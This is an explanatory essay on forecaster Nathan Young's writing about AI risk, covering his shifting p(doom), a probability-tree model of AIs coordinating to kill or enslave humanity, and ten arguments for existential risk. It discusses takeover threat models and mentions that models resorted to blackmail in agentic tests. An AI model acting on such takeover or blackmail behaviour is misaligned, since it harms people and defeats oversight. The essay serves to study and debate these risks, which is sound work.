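# Nathan Young's essays on AI risk, forecasting and disagreement

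## Nathan Young and his view of AI risk

Nathan Young is a forecaster and software developer who writes about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how people who disagree about this could argue better. He makes forecasts for the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, and builds web tools that collect opinions and probabilities. He is also active in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He publishes his writing on AI in his Substack newsletter, Predictive Text, and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

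AI is only one of the newsletter's subjects. Nathan Young shares the newsletter with Terry Young, an emeritus professor of healthcare systems, under the tagline "Forecasting, short stories, goodness". Reletter's directory entry for *Predictive Text* lists an essay on death, advice for journalists, a recommendation of the animated series *Pantheon*, and a post about FindingConsensus.AI, a site where Nathan Young and colleagues chart public figures' answers to questions about AI.

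Young came to forecasting through Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, as he explained in Futurati Podcast's *Nathan Young on forecasting, prediction markets, and designing good policy*. But in *5 person dev team*, a grant application on the charitable funding site Manifund, he wrote that forecasting "isn't very useful for decision makers", because forecasters pick the wrong outcomes and leave out the inputs that somebody could change. He offered two software tools as a remedy. Estimaker lets a user build a tree of linked probabilities, and Viewpoints aggregates the opinions of large groups. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, paid for the early work on Viewpoints. Young also used Estimaker to elicit numerical models of AI from podcast guests, including the researcher Katja Grace, his co-author on a list of ten arguments for existential risk. He told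 potential donors that there was some chance the whole line of work was a dead end.

### What the numbers mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but the term has no standard event or deadline. Two people who both answer 5% may still disagree, because one may mean that AI kills everyone before 2100 and the other that humans lose control of their future at any date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but forecasters also differ on exactly what qualifies.

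A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 20 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% values the contract at 30 cents and buys, which pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks the chance is 10% sells, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so people read 20 cents as a probability of 20%. Some markets use real money. Others use only reputation, which Young told the Futurati Podcast is often enough. He added that markets work best when traders know exactly what will count as the event happening, and that this is harder to arrange than it looks. Markets on human extinction have a further problem, because no one would be alive to collect the payout. In March 2021 Young posted a policy-prize entry on existential risk and prediction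 markets.

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. If someone gives a 60% chance to AGI by 2040, and a 10% chance to catastrophe given AGI by then, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. Somebody else might reach the same 6% from a 12% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it comes. These two people would probably want quite different policies. Estimaker's trees require them to show the separate probabilities behind the 6%.

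### From 2–9% to about 1%

In April 2024 Young appeared on Consistently Candid, a podcast about AI safety and philosophy. In the notes to the episode, *Nathan Young on forecasting, AI risk & regulation* (2024), the host called him a "tentative AI optimist" and gave his p(doom) as 2 to 9%. The notes don't define "doom" or include a deadline, so the range is hard to compare with other people's estimates. "Optimist" is also relative here, since even the low end is a one in fifty chance of catastrophe.

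Young defends publishing rough figures of this kind. In *All of Nathan Young's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he placed himself in the camp that makes up statistics and is open about it. He thinks a number is better than no number, and a carefully considered number is better still. A forum user called Arepo worried about making it normal to state a figure when listeners have no idea how the speaker reached it or how sure they are of it. That worry applies fairly directly to a bare "2 to 9%".

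The clearest evidence of Young's view on pausing AGI research, one of the podcast's topics, is a donation he made in 2023. He gave $100 to Holly Elmore, an activist organising people in favour of a moratorium on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He wrote that the AI companies were cooperating at the time, but that "good negotiation requires alternatives if negotiation breaks down", and he wanted some pushback ready in case they stopped. He was supporting a credible threat to slow AI down, which doesn't commit him to wanting an immediate moratorium.

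By September 2025, Young had lowered his p(doom) to about 1%, from 5% a couple of years before, according to *My AI Vibes are Shifting* (Young, 2025), which he posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He labelled both figures "vibewise" and said he had written the piece in about half an hour, as a step towards a more robust calculation. The remembered 5% is within the range from the podcast and the new 1% is below it, so his view did move, at least if he meant the same event each time.

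He separates the general risk that AI poses to any civilisation roughly like ours from the local risk specific to our own situation, given where the world stood in 2015 and stands now. He thinks the local risk matters much less, unless the general risk is around 50/50. A possible reason is that the same local good news lowers the risk by more percentage points when the general risk is near 50%. Going from 5% to 1% changes the odds from 19 to 1 against to 99 to 1 against, which is about a fivefold fall. The same fivefold fall would take a 50% risk down to about 16%, a drop of 34 percentage points instead of four.

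Oddly, nearly all of Young's reasons for feeling better are local. The only general consideration he marks as lowering the risk is that humans have often expected the end of the world and have almost always reasoned badly about it. That was as true in 2023 as in 2025, so the fall in his estimate of the risk must come from the local considerations.

### How well the reasons hold up

The first of them is time. In 2025 Young had the impression that forecasters were moving their median dates for AGI later, which would give governments longer to regulate before AI made up half the economy. A LessWrong reader, replying under *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, agreed that the dates had moved later since early 2025, but not since 2023. The objection seems right, and it matters because Young's headline compares his view with the one he held a couple of years earlier.

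He also thought OpenAI or Anthropic was less likely to grow to $100 trillion and crowd out everyone else because Google, Meta, DeepSeek and many others were taking a share of AI revenue. More companies give governments more room to stand between them and stop any one of them from deploying a world-destroying AGI. He points out that companies are already very powerful, yet Tesla has no army and no firm has replaced the East India Company. Divided revenue should also make it harder to justify the enormous data centres that stronger models need.

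One reader used the first half of this argument to reach the opposite conclusion. If a single dangerous deployment is enough to cause disaster, the reader argued, governments need a failure rate close to zero, which is harder to get from 20 or 30 racing companies than from three. In a made-up example where each company independently has a 1% chance of a disastrous release, the chance of at least one is about 3% with three companies and about 22% with 25. Young could answer that competition lowers each company's chance by leaving it less money for giant training runs. Whether that reduction is large enough is an empirical question, and he offers no estimate.

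Young's other source of comfort is public hostility to AI. Artists and teachers dislike AI, and he expects such groups to seize on any reason to obstruct it, often a bad one. He cites as an example the defeat of the "AI moratorium", a 2025 proposal in the US Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

He weighs these against a specific danger from the rivalry between the United States and China. If China seemed likely to pull ahead, the US might invest heavily in AI with little restraint. He also lists general geopolitical instability as a reason for worry, but admits that he may be counting the same thing twice.

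He lists some considerations without saying which way they shift his view. He thought the cost of chips and energy might slow progress, but he hadn't done the sums, and he asked for someone careful to do them. A commenter named AnthonyC replied that a growing share of computing power goes to serving paying customers, so companies will build more of it if doing so is profitable. If the companies fail, others can buy the data centres cheaply, as happened with fibre-optic cable after the 1990s.

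Young was also undecided about training. Training current models on human text seems to bring them closer to human wishes than one might have expected. But training a model on faulty code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and future developers may rely less on text and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A reader added that models that warmly agree with human values in conversation had resorted to blackmail in tests where they acted as agents.

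The hardest part of the essay to square with his conclusion is about time in a different sense. Young finds it credible that humanity gets only one attempt at AI, because AGI might lock in a bad outcome. If the attempt lasts a thousand years, he thinks that is probably fine. If it lasts ten, his feeling is that "we should stop building AI now", since he doubts that people are competent enough to manage it. He then estimates the length. A set of AI timelines that he had combined with a colleague gave a median date of 2030, with a 90th percentile of 2045, and counting from the launch of ChatGPT, which he places in about 2024, he gets six years. (ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the count should be over seven.)

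Both figures are below ten. Taken at face value, his own median puts the world in the case where he would stop. But he recommends focusing on AI and understanding it, and not necessarily pushing for a slowdown in the next two years. These positions are compatible if he thinks lock-in is fairly unlikely, but he gives no probability for it. One critic saw only about a 10% chance that humanity could stop, even if it ought to.

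Several readers thought the list left out the main questions, which are how hard it is to control a system much smarter than its makers and whether anyone will build one soon. One of them answered "very hard" and "quite soon", and added that the risk also depends on whether people could use a slightly superhuman system to control a smarter one, and so on up the scale. If control is that difficult, the number of companies and the public mood make little difference. The essay doesn't say how hard Young thinks control is, though his 1% must depend on some view of this.

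When a commenter called J Bostock asked what the other 95 to 99% of futures look like, Young said he expected governments to mediate between many AI actors, prevent any one from controlling everything, and tax them to pay for the service. He asked why SpaceX doesn't run a country. The reply was that rockets and engineers can't do everything a state does, whereas an AGI could supply labour, capital and organisation at once, and would have no reason to obey tax law once it could kill the people enforcing it. The defence of Young's side in the thread was that AI companies would still depend on long supply chains, contractors and land, and that governments have power over all of these. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems will continue to need people. Young's historical examples can't settle that, because every company in them needed people.

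On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *My AI Vibes are Shifting* asked how the considerations add up to a fall from 5% to 1%. Young doesn't explain this in the post. He ranks the considerations roughly and says which way most of them push his estimate, but not by how much. A LessWrong commenter objected more sharply, saying that a p(doom) is a prediction, whatever its author calls it, and that publishing one based on vibes pollutes the community's thinking. Young replied that downvoting people who clearly set out their considerations penalizes disagreement. Another reader rejected most of his reasoning but upvoted the post anyway, and suspected that people really disliked it for going against local opinion.

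### Credit for worrying early

In a later LessWrong post, *I want to bitch about the increase salience of AI risk*, Young complains that the public is becoming aware of the dangers of AI and that the people who spent the previous five years talking about them won't get much thanks. He says he doesn't endorse the feeling. He thinks it's good that people are realising that AI involves tradeoffs they may not accept, and that they might want it to go more slowly. He gives no new p(doom), but says he has tended to be less worried than most of his readers and still is.

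Some replies gave him the praise he had asked for. A newcomer wrote that the cause was more credible because people had been concerned before ChatGPT existed. Another reader, who had begun worrying about AI around 1999, doubted that anyone could measure what early worriers had achieved and conceded that their own effect might have been zero or negative. A third, less sympathetic reader wrote that effort alone doesn't spread a message, and that many public statements by people worried about AI do harm because they sound hostile and use language outsiders can't follow.

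## A numerical model of AI risk and later scenarios

Young gave no calculation for his 1% estimate in September 2025, but he had published an earlier one. In *AI risk/reward*, Young (2023) built a tree of linked probabilities that runs from the arrival of very capable AI to the death or enslavement of humanity. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 May 2023, after about two days' work. The tree gives a 3% chance that AIs kill or enslave humanity by 2050, within the 2 to 9% range he gave a year later. The post also gives a 13% chance that people end ageing by 2050, his example of what a win might look like.

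Young tells readers not to take his headline values for doom and victory seriously. The statistician George Box said that all models are wrong but some are useful, and Young adds that most long-term forecasts are wrong but making them is useful. He wanted readers to find the inputs they disagreed with and correct them. He calls himself one of the worst offenders for talking about p(doom), and says people who do so "end up arguing over a made up number" when they could be comparing predictions about the next three years or so. He thinks forecasts beyond three years are terrible. The main dates in his own model are 17 and 27 years out, so by his standard the useful part is the nearer questions he attaches to the branches.

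### The first branches

The tree starts with the chance that, by 2040, AI can do every task a human can do using the internet, as well as the best humans and at least as fast. Young puts this at 65%, and he excludes physical work. His summary sets a stricter test, in which the human can also use AI tools.

On one of the nearer-term questions, Young gives a 20% chance that AI will run every function of a hedge fund in 2030. He has in mind a profitable $1 billion fund that is market neutral (it aims to make money whether prices in general rise or fall). He thinks such a fund would cover much of what people mean by AGI, since the AI would have to make decisions, find valuable insights and deal with human institutions at scale. He would be less impressed if the fund's AI didn't delegate to other AI agents, because it might only be very good at one narrow kind of prediction.

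The 65% covers both the case where a fund succeeds, which has a 20% chance, and the case where none does, so multiplying the two figures would be a mistake. The 20% affects how much he should change his estimate once he learns which case is true. Suppose a successful fund would raise the chance of the 2040 event to 95%. For the overall figure to stay at 65%, the chance without such a fund has to be (0.65 − 0.20 × 0.95) / 0.80, or 57.5%. A success would then raise his estimate by 30 percentage points, while a failure would lower it by only 7.5.

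If AI does reach that level, the next branch is how many agents are at the top. Young calls the world "monolithic" if between one and five agents are about ten times better than all the rest, and "myriad" if there are six or more top agents. He counts agents, not models, and one model can run as many agents at once. His summary gives 18% to a monolithic world and 82% to a myriad one, though the body of the post has 19% and 81%. He leans towards myriad because he doubts an AI could improve itself quickly and remain the same agent. An AI that builds a smarter successor has to make sure the successor shares its goals, which is the alignment problem humans already have. He also suspects the most agentic models won't be the most profitable, and credits Katja Grace with the point that customers want someone to carry out tasks, not to replan their whole lives.

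The 18% is conditional on the 65% event, so the chance of a world with few dominant agents is 0.65 × 0.18, or about 12%. The chance of a world with many is 0.65 × 0.82, or about 53%. The remaining 35% is the chance of no such AI by 2040.

### Resources and motives

Young then asks how much of the economy AI will control, and his figures are hard to interpret. The summary describes an event, a single AGI in de facto control of most of world GDP in 2040, but then gives a "median" of 30% GDP control if there are few agents and 26% if there are many. Since a median describes a quantity rather than the probability of an event, these figures are probably shares of GDP. On that reading, he thinks that in a world with few agents, AI is as likely to control more than 30% of GDP as less. The chance that it controls a majority would then be less than one half, but how much less depends on the spread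 of his estimates. A median of 30% also fits badly with his later guess that a few dominant agents would control most of the resources. Neither figure can be used in a multiplication as the probability of an AI takeover.

The inputs about motives are clearer. Young gives an 85% chance that AI agents will avoid plans involving slavery or genocide if there are many agents, and 45% if there are few. People reject such plans as repulsive even when they might work, and he asks whether AIs will do the same. He thinks language models have fairly human preferences unless someone deliberately prompts them otherwise, and that companies lose money if their products occasionally endorse genocide. A world where a few agents are far ahead of everyone else feels more alien to him, and he expects its agents to be more alien too.

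He separately estimates a 28% chance that AIs, on average, really want good things for people if there are few agents, and 13% if there are many. The first figure is higher because a few agents are more like a single mind, which could be thoroughly good, while a large crowd of AIs will have many small goals. Weighted by the probabilities of the first branches, these figures give about a 10% chance of superhuman AI that is actively benevolent.

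Young's numbers also give a substantial probability to a middle outcome, which he calls "neutopia". If every benevolent AI is also averse to slavery and genocide, then in 72% of the worlds with many agents the AIs are neither benevolent nor willing to enslave anyone. Together with the 17% from the other branch, this comes to about 40% of all futures. Most of his 13% for ending ageing comes from neutopia. Young says most people in his circle think that AGI will go really well if it doesn't go badly, and that they should say so more often, but his own numbers suggest something more ordinary.

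Young next estimates the chance that AIs would have plans that go better with humans out of the way. He gives 50% to plans that benefit from enslaving people and 10% to plans that benefit from killing them, for the total of 60% in his summary. He admits that he can't think of good arguments here. He chose the total partly because 90% seemed too high, and he says he could be persuaded to raise it. If there are many agents, they would also need to coordinate against humans. He puts the chance of this at 42%, because AIs may understand one another better than they understand people.

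### How the inputs combine

Young doesn't write out the multiplication that leads to 3%, but his inputs allow a rough version. Suppose the 60% applies equally in both worlds and is independent of whether the AIs are averse to slavery and genocide. With few agents, the chance that they lack the aversion and would gain from human death or slavery is 0.55 × 0.60, or 33%. With many agents, which would also have to coordinate, it is 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.42, or about 3.8%. Weighting these by 12% and 53% gives about 3.9% and 2.0%, for a total of 5.9%.

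The 5.9% is the chance that AIs have the motive and, where they need it, the coordination. They would still have to hold enough resources and succeed in a coup. If the chance of meeting both of those conditions were about one half, the result would be Young's 3%.

| Change to one input | Few agents | Many agents | No such AI by 2040 | Motive and coordination in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 53% | 35% | 5.9% |
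| Chance of AI by 2040 rises from 65% to 90% | 16% | 74% | 10% | 8.1% |
| Chance of few agents rises from 18% to 50% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% | 12% |
| Aversion among many agents falls from 85% to 70% | 12% | 53% | 35% | 7.9% |

About two thirds of the risk comes from the world with few agents, although Young thinks the world with many is more than four times as likely. Someone who accepted his other numbers but thought the two worlds equally likely would get double the total risk. Even a large change to the date of superhuman AI has a smaller effect.

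The rough calculation is a little low because the first branch stops in 2040, while the catastrophe could happen as late as 2050. The 35% of futures without such AI by 2040 include some in which it arrives during the following decade, and the calculation leaves these out.

### The case for many agents

Young prefers a world of many agents because they can check one another, an idea he says isn't his own. He argues that AI risk could be a strongest-link problem, since any terrible plan would probably need a chain of AIs to carry it out and would fail if just one of them reported it. People who worry about AI often treat it instead as a weakest-link problem, in which one bad system is enough for disaster.

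The argument is strong if the AIs decide independently. If a plan needs 20 of them and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. But if all 20 are copies of one model, given similar instructions, they may all report or all stay quiet, and the chance of silence could be nearly 90%. Young thinks AIs might coordinate against people because they will be similar to one another, but that similarity also makes a report less likely. The argument also doesn't cover a plan that one AI can carry out alone. Young adds that schemes involving code are especially fragile, because coding is brittle and models have few large public repositories to learn from. That point is much less convincing now that AI agents write so much working software.

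He therefore suggests that developers could train AIs to report to a set channel, or to each other, when they suspect they are part of something malicious. Rules could also require a human to take part in any transaction above a certain size, so that AIs can't easily gather large resources. If AI improves very suddenly, he thinks it may be better to have only one company working on it, but if progress is gradual, he would rather have many AIs at a similar level.

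### Borrowing from superforecasters

The final numbers include an adjustment to the tree's output. Young says he moved his estimate of catastrophe a bit towards the median of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, because doing this usually improves his forecasts.

Young adjusted his figure for ageing heavily toward what he thought superforecasters would say. His own estimate was 43%, he guessed that they would say no more than 1%, and he settled on 13%. He calls this adjustment his "bodge factor" and says he doesn't like to hide it. A simple average of 43% and 1% is 22%, whereas 13% gives the superforecasters about 70% of the weight.

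The choice of averaging formula can change the answer by a factor of three. In *Nathan Young's Shortform*, his page of short posts on LessWrong, Young leaned towards the geometric mean for a different problem. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here is 6.6%. But the same method gives a 75% chance that ageing does *not* end, and the two probabilities don't add up to 100%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids this and gives about 8%.

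Not everyone agrees that superforecasters deserve that much weight on AI. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one contributor gave little weight to a set of superforecaster estimates from 2022 because they predated ChatGPT and the same forecasters had made very inaccurate predictions about computing power. The contributor added that the forecasters didn't seem to know much about AI, and that their track records came from near-term political events, which may not show how well they can make long-term forecasts of a new technology. The first two objections are specific to this group, but the last would apply to almost any superforecasters Young might have used.

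### What readers made of it

Young asked for corrections and got almost none. The forum post drew five comments, two of them his own replies, and nobody disputed any of his numbers. The copy of *AI risk/reward* on LessWrong got three points and no comments. Johanna Wilder called the idea of AIs that report wrongdoing "genius", and Young replied that someone else had mentioned it to him. Vasco Grilo only praised the work.

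In the other exchange, Javier Prieto asked whether the software took data from Manifold, a prediction market site, or only ran a model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities. Young said that it ran on Squiggle and that he had attached the Manifold markets by hand. He said a feature that used a GPT model to write new branches existed but was "pretty bad". He hoped to interview researchers and build their models too.

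A forum user later made more serious criticisms of the general practice of making up statistics and saying so. The user told Young that the practice leans away from extreme probabilities, because people find it hard to assert a very small one even when the true figure is tiny. The user also thought that focusing on specific pathways draws attention to whatever is easiest to define. Both points apply to the 2023 model. None of its inputs is below 10%, and it follows only one route to disaster, in which AIs themselves kill or enslave people. It leaves out the possibility that someone uses obedient AI to seize power.

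Even so, the tree partly addresses Arepo's worry about bare numbers. Arepo would like people to state their beliefs as probability distributions, so that readers could replace any they disagreed with and run a simulation. Young's model was a rough attempt at this, although he had to store it in a web link, which sometimes broke because it was so long.

### The signpost for 2027

One of Young's nearer-term questions is whether a single language model will already be ten times more competent than all the others in 2027. If one is, he would think it more plausible that a few agents will dominate later.

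Benchmark scores can't show whether any model has such a lead. On a test marked out of 100, no model can score ten times as high as a rival that scores above 10. The size of a lead also depends on whether one counts correct answers or mistakes. A model that gets 99% of questions right has only 1.1 times as many correct answers as one that gets 90%, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. Which ratio better measures competence depends on the job, and for a long task in which any error ruins the result, it may well be the ratio of mistakes. Public tests also leave out models that companies haven't released.

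Also, the signpost is about models, but it is supposed to inform a branch about agents. A company with a model far ahead of the others could run a million copies of it. Young's definition would count these as many agents, but if they all had the same goal, the world might be dangerous in the way he expects a world with few agents to be.

### Combining forecasts of AGI

Young has also built a dashboard of forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which the blog Astral Codex Ten featured on 13 January 2026. The blog had earlier given him $5,000 to write forecasting questions and to bring forecasters and effective altruists closer. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Mantic Monday* (2026), the audio version of the same column, describes prediction markets growing from millions to billions in monthly volume. But sports made up 81% of the volume at Kalshi and 37% at Polymarket, two of the biggest markets, so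 this growth doesn't mean many more people are thinking hard about AGI.

Combining forecasts of AGI is difficult because they differ in form and subject. On his shortform page, Young asked how to merge two such forecasts. One was a yes-or-no market on whether an AI would pass a Turing test before 2030. In this test, a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The other forecast gave the probability that "weakly general AI" would be publicly known by each date. Metaculus, a forecasting site, uses this term for a single system that can pass a short list of varied tests.

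Suppose the market probability for 2030 is 40% and the dated forecast is 60%. Averaging them gives 50% for 2030 but no figure for any other year. One way to fill in the other years is to rescale the dated forecast so that it passes through 50% in 2030. A 30% chance by 2028 would shrink in proportion to 25%, and an 80% chance by 2035 would become 75%. The result looks like a forecast of one event, but it combines forecasts of two different events. A system might fool a judge in conversation and fail the other tests, or pass most of the other tests and still be easy to spot as a machine.

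The combined timelines that Young cited in September 2025, probably from an early version of the same dashboard, had a median of 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2045. A straight line between those points gives about a 77% chance of AGI by 2040, compared with 65% in his 2023 model. He may have come to expect AGI sooner, but part of the gap could come from different definitions of AGI, since matching the best humans at every task on the internet is much harder than passing a Turing test.

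### If nobody is kind, and a story set in 2039

In a later essay on LessWrong, Young asks how the future would turn out if nobody were kind, and where money and power would end up. He expects reality to fall between that world and a purely altruistic one, and thinks altruists may find it useful to consider where power would otherwise go.

The 2023 model has inputs for how kind AIs are but not for how kind people are, and it divides resources between humans and AIs without specifying which humans get them. It can still represent a version of the essay's assumption. Setting the chance of benevolent AI to zero removes the 10% of futures with actively benevolent AI but doesn't change the danger, because aversion to slavery and genocide is a separate input. Setting that to zero as well raises the chance of motive and coordination from 5.9% to about 20%. Most of the danger then comes from the world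 with many agents, which had looked much safer than the other world. Its safety in the model depends mostly on the 85% chance that its agents find such plans repulsive, and much less on the difficulty of coordinating.

Young has also published a short story about a good AI future, set in 2039, a year before the model's first deadline. The narrator's job, which their grandparents wouldn't recognise, began with a fascination with onggi, the big brown jars Koreans use for kimchi. Such a job could exist even if AI had already reached the level in the model's first branch, because that branch covers only what a person can do through the internet.

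## Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk

Young's 2023 model follows a single route to disaster. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which he wrote with Katja Grace, covers a much wider range of arguments (Grace and Young, 2024). It breaks each one into a few numbered premises, lists some counterarguments, and names people who have discussed the argument favourably. Readers could vote on whether they found each argument compelling. The post appeared on 13 August 2024 on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, and later on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It is a snapshot of a wiki page, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, written primarily by Grace, with Young and Josh Hart.

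The ten arguments are:

1. **Competent non-aligned agents:** people will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and those goals will be bad for humans.
2. **Second species:** humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so AI that does both better than humans will dominate them.
3. **Loss of control via inferiority:** AI will become so much better at making decisions that people will hand most decisions over, as a child king might to his advisers.
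4. **Loss of control via speed:** AI may make events move too fast for people to choose between outcomes in any meaningful way.
5. **Human non-alignment:** AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic.
6. **Catastrophic tools:** AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands.
7. **Powerful black boxes:** developers don't understand the inner workings of the systems they train, so powerful ones may do unintended harm on a huge scale.
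8. **Multi-agent dynamics:** competition can lead to results that nobody wants, and AI will make competition more intense.
9. **Large impacts:** AI will change society a great deal, and large changes generally bring large risks.
10. **Expert opinion:** the median AI researcher or forecaster often gives something like a 0.4% to 5% chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power.

Young names supporters of the arguments and gives an 80% chance that each person would have endorsed the argument at the time of the quoted statement. The list has 20 attributions, so by his estimate about four are wrong.

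### Competent non-aligned agents

An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals autonomously. The argument has three premises: people will build agents, they won't work out how to give the agents goals compatible with human welfare and values, and the agents will be competent enough to gain the power they need, because developers will build or select them for competence. If all three are true, AIs will mostly control the future and direct it in ways that are bad for people.

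Grace and Young list three counterarguments. The goals AI systems end up with may not harm people. Power takes many forms, and an advantage in competence may not eventually outweigh all the others. The argument also seems to apply to corporations, so its supporters need to explain why those aren't an existential risk.

The argument's premise is that people will build agents, and AI companies already sell agents that carry out long software tasks with little supervision. But these may not be agents in the sense the argument needs. The longer version on AI Impacts' wiki, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), counts a system as goal-directed if it systematically makes some states of the world more likely than others. An ordinary horse does this to some extent, and it is plausibly worth more to its owner than a horse that zealously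 optimised for one thing. The market for agents shows that some goal-directed behaviour is valuable, but customers might prefer agents closer to the ordinary horse than to the zealous one.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that people will fail to give AI acceptable goals. The wiki page gives several reasons to believe this. Nobody has a full description of any human's goals, or a practical way to produce one. A goal like "increase company.com revenue" is much easier to come up with, and it might make the company a lot of money for a while. But a powerful system with only that goal would have no ethics beyond the laws that were still too expensive to break. Training may also produce a system with different goals from the ones its developers intended.

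On the other side, people's goals already vary, and an AI trained imperfectly to match one person's goals might still be well within the human range. The argument depends on how much error is tolerable, and AI Impacts calls it "suggestive but not watertight". It also assumes that nobody makes any further special effort to reduce the risk.

A reader of the AI Impacts post on LessWrong found the premise about goals more persuasive when computers couldn't understand language. Today's models learn from human writing and know a lot about what people want. But an AI can understand a wish without sharing it. The wiki quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who says the danger is AI that predicts the world correctly and steers it towards outcomes people don't want. Such an AI would understand human wishes very well.

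The premise about competence is also less secure than it sounds. AIs would be competing with people who have the latest technology, including other AIs. Some tasks may also not have much room for improvement. No machine can outperform a good human player at noughts and crosses, and it is hard to see how anyone could design a fork twice as good as existing ones. Nobody knows whether persuasion and military strategy have similarly little room for improvement.

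### Human non-alignment

This argument applies even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants, a possibility Young's 2023 model left out. Its premises are that people who agree about what is good in today's world might choose very different futures if they had much more power, and that AI may give some of them that power. The result may then be catastrophic by most other people's values.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a Christian and a utilitarian (someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing). Both might work to reduce poverty now. But with enough power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might see the other's future as a terrible loss.

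The listed counterarguments are that human values might be fairly similar, possibly after a lot of reflection, and that the argument applies to anything that empowers humans, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous.

The argument depends most on the claim that values diverge under great power. If nearly everyone would choose a similar future, it wouldn't matter much who got to choose. But divergence isn't quite enough for a catastrophe. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle for red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take the other's share. So the danger is greatest if people want as many resources as they can get.

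A LessWrong reader of the AI Impacts post doubted that most people want the whole universe. Many would be satisfied with a small region, the reader argued, and they could band together against anyone who wanted all of it. Someone replied that the side that wants to win always beats the side that wants to be left alone. Another reader pointed out, sarcastically, that no country has conquered all its rivals since the nuclear age began. That is some comfort, but it is a poor guide to a world in which one group has a long lead in AI, because several rival countries got nuclear weapons.

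### Catastrophic tools

The third argument is that some technologies other than AI would threaten humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will make harmful technologies much faster to develop and much more widely available. AI development would therefore pose an existential risk. One counterargument is that people aren't highly likely to use a catastrophic technology just because it has been developed. Another is that technologies dangerous enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI. A LessWrong reader dismissed this second counterargument, saying that AI can already predict protein structures and has obvious uses in biological weapons.

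Wider access to catastrophic tools is the premise that matters most. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* gives the natural reply to an argument based only on faster development, which is that AI should also speed up work on defences. Wider access is a harder problem because defenders may have to stop every group that wants to cause a disaster.

The same page has a more specific version. Large projects have always needed many workers, and most people won't work on a genocide, which has put such projects at a disadvantage. If AI can supply the labour, a handful of people could carry out a genocide even if everyone else refused to help. This distinguishes AI from most other technologies, though AI Impacts concedes that the argument doesn't show how large the effect is. The effect would be small if AIs refused the work, as most people do, or reported it, as Young hopes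 they might.

The page quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, in support. In the 2024 passage, he wrote that there was no strong evidence that the general-purpose AI of the time posed this risk, but that future large-scale threats were hard to rule out. Calling this a favourable discussion slightly overstates his support.

### Why the ten can't be added up

Several of the arguments can cover the same disaster. Suppose a small sect uses AI agents to design and release an engineered plague. The plague would count under catastrophic tools, and the sect's wishes under human non-alignment. If the agents had manipulated the sect for their own purposes, the deaths would also count under competent non-aligned agents. A reader who gave each of these three arguments a 2% chance and added them to get 6% could be counting one disaster three times.

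All three arguments also assume that AI will become far more capable, so evidence that progress was about to stall would weaken them all. The arguments from agents and from human non-alignment both assume that a modest difference in values can become catastrophic when somebody has enough power. Grace and Young warn in a footnote that the ten arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts.

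Expert opinion also overlaps with the other nine arguments, because experts presumably reached their estimates partly by thinking about arguments like them. Anyone who has already weighed those arguments should therefore learn less from the experts' estimates.

A commenter on LessWrong opposed asking voters for one likelihood ratio per argument, because the ratios aren't conditionally independent. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and how far an argument should move someone depends on which of the others they have already taken into account.

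Treating overlapping arguments as independent can greatly inflate a reader's estimate. A reader who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, might double those odds on hearing any one of the ten arguments alone. Doubling the odds ten times multiplies them by 1,024, which gives a probability of about 91%. If the ten arguments contain only four separate pieces of evidence, the factor is 16 and the probability is about 14%.

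### The reader polls and the public

In the reader polls, people chose one of four answers to the question "do you find this argument compelling?" for each argument. Grace and Young sent Effective Altruism Forum readers to the LessWrong poll, where respondents found the argument from expert opinion the least compelling of the ten.

One person in the thread was surprised by this, because experts might not have agreed that AI is risky, but they do. Others answered that AI experts had mostly dismissed AGI until recently, and that their forecasts in AI Impacts' own surveys differed by 20 years when the wording changed slightly. Another objection was that knowing what experts believe doesn't help a researcher or a politician think of a solution.

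These voters chose to read a long post about AI risk. Their answers can show which arguments appeal to people who already follow the subject, and perhaps which ones they are tired of hearing, but not what would persuade the public, let alone which arguments are sound. The question was also ambiguous. One reader of the AI Impacts blog couldn't tell whether the arguments were meant to show that catastrophe is possible or that it is likely, assumed they meant likely, and often voted no. Someone who thought the risk was 10% and well worth working on could vote the same way as someone who thought it was nonsense.

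One LessWrong commenter suggested instead asking voters what probability of catastrophe they would give after seeing only that argument. Young replied that readers had his and Grace's permission to test other formats.

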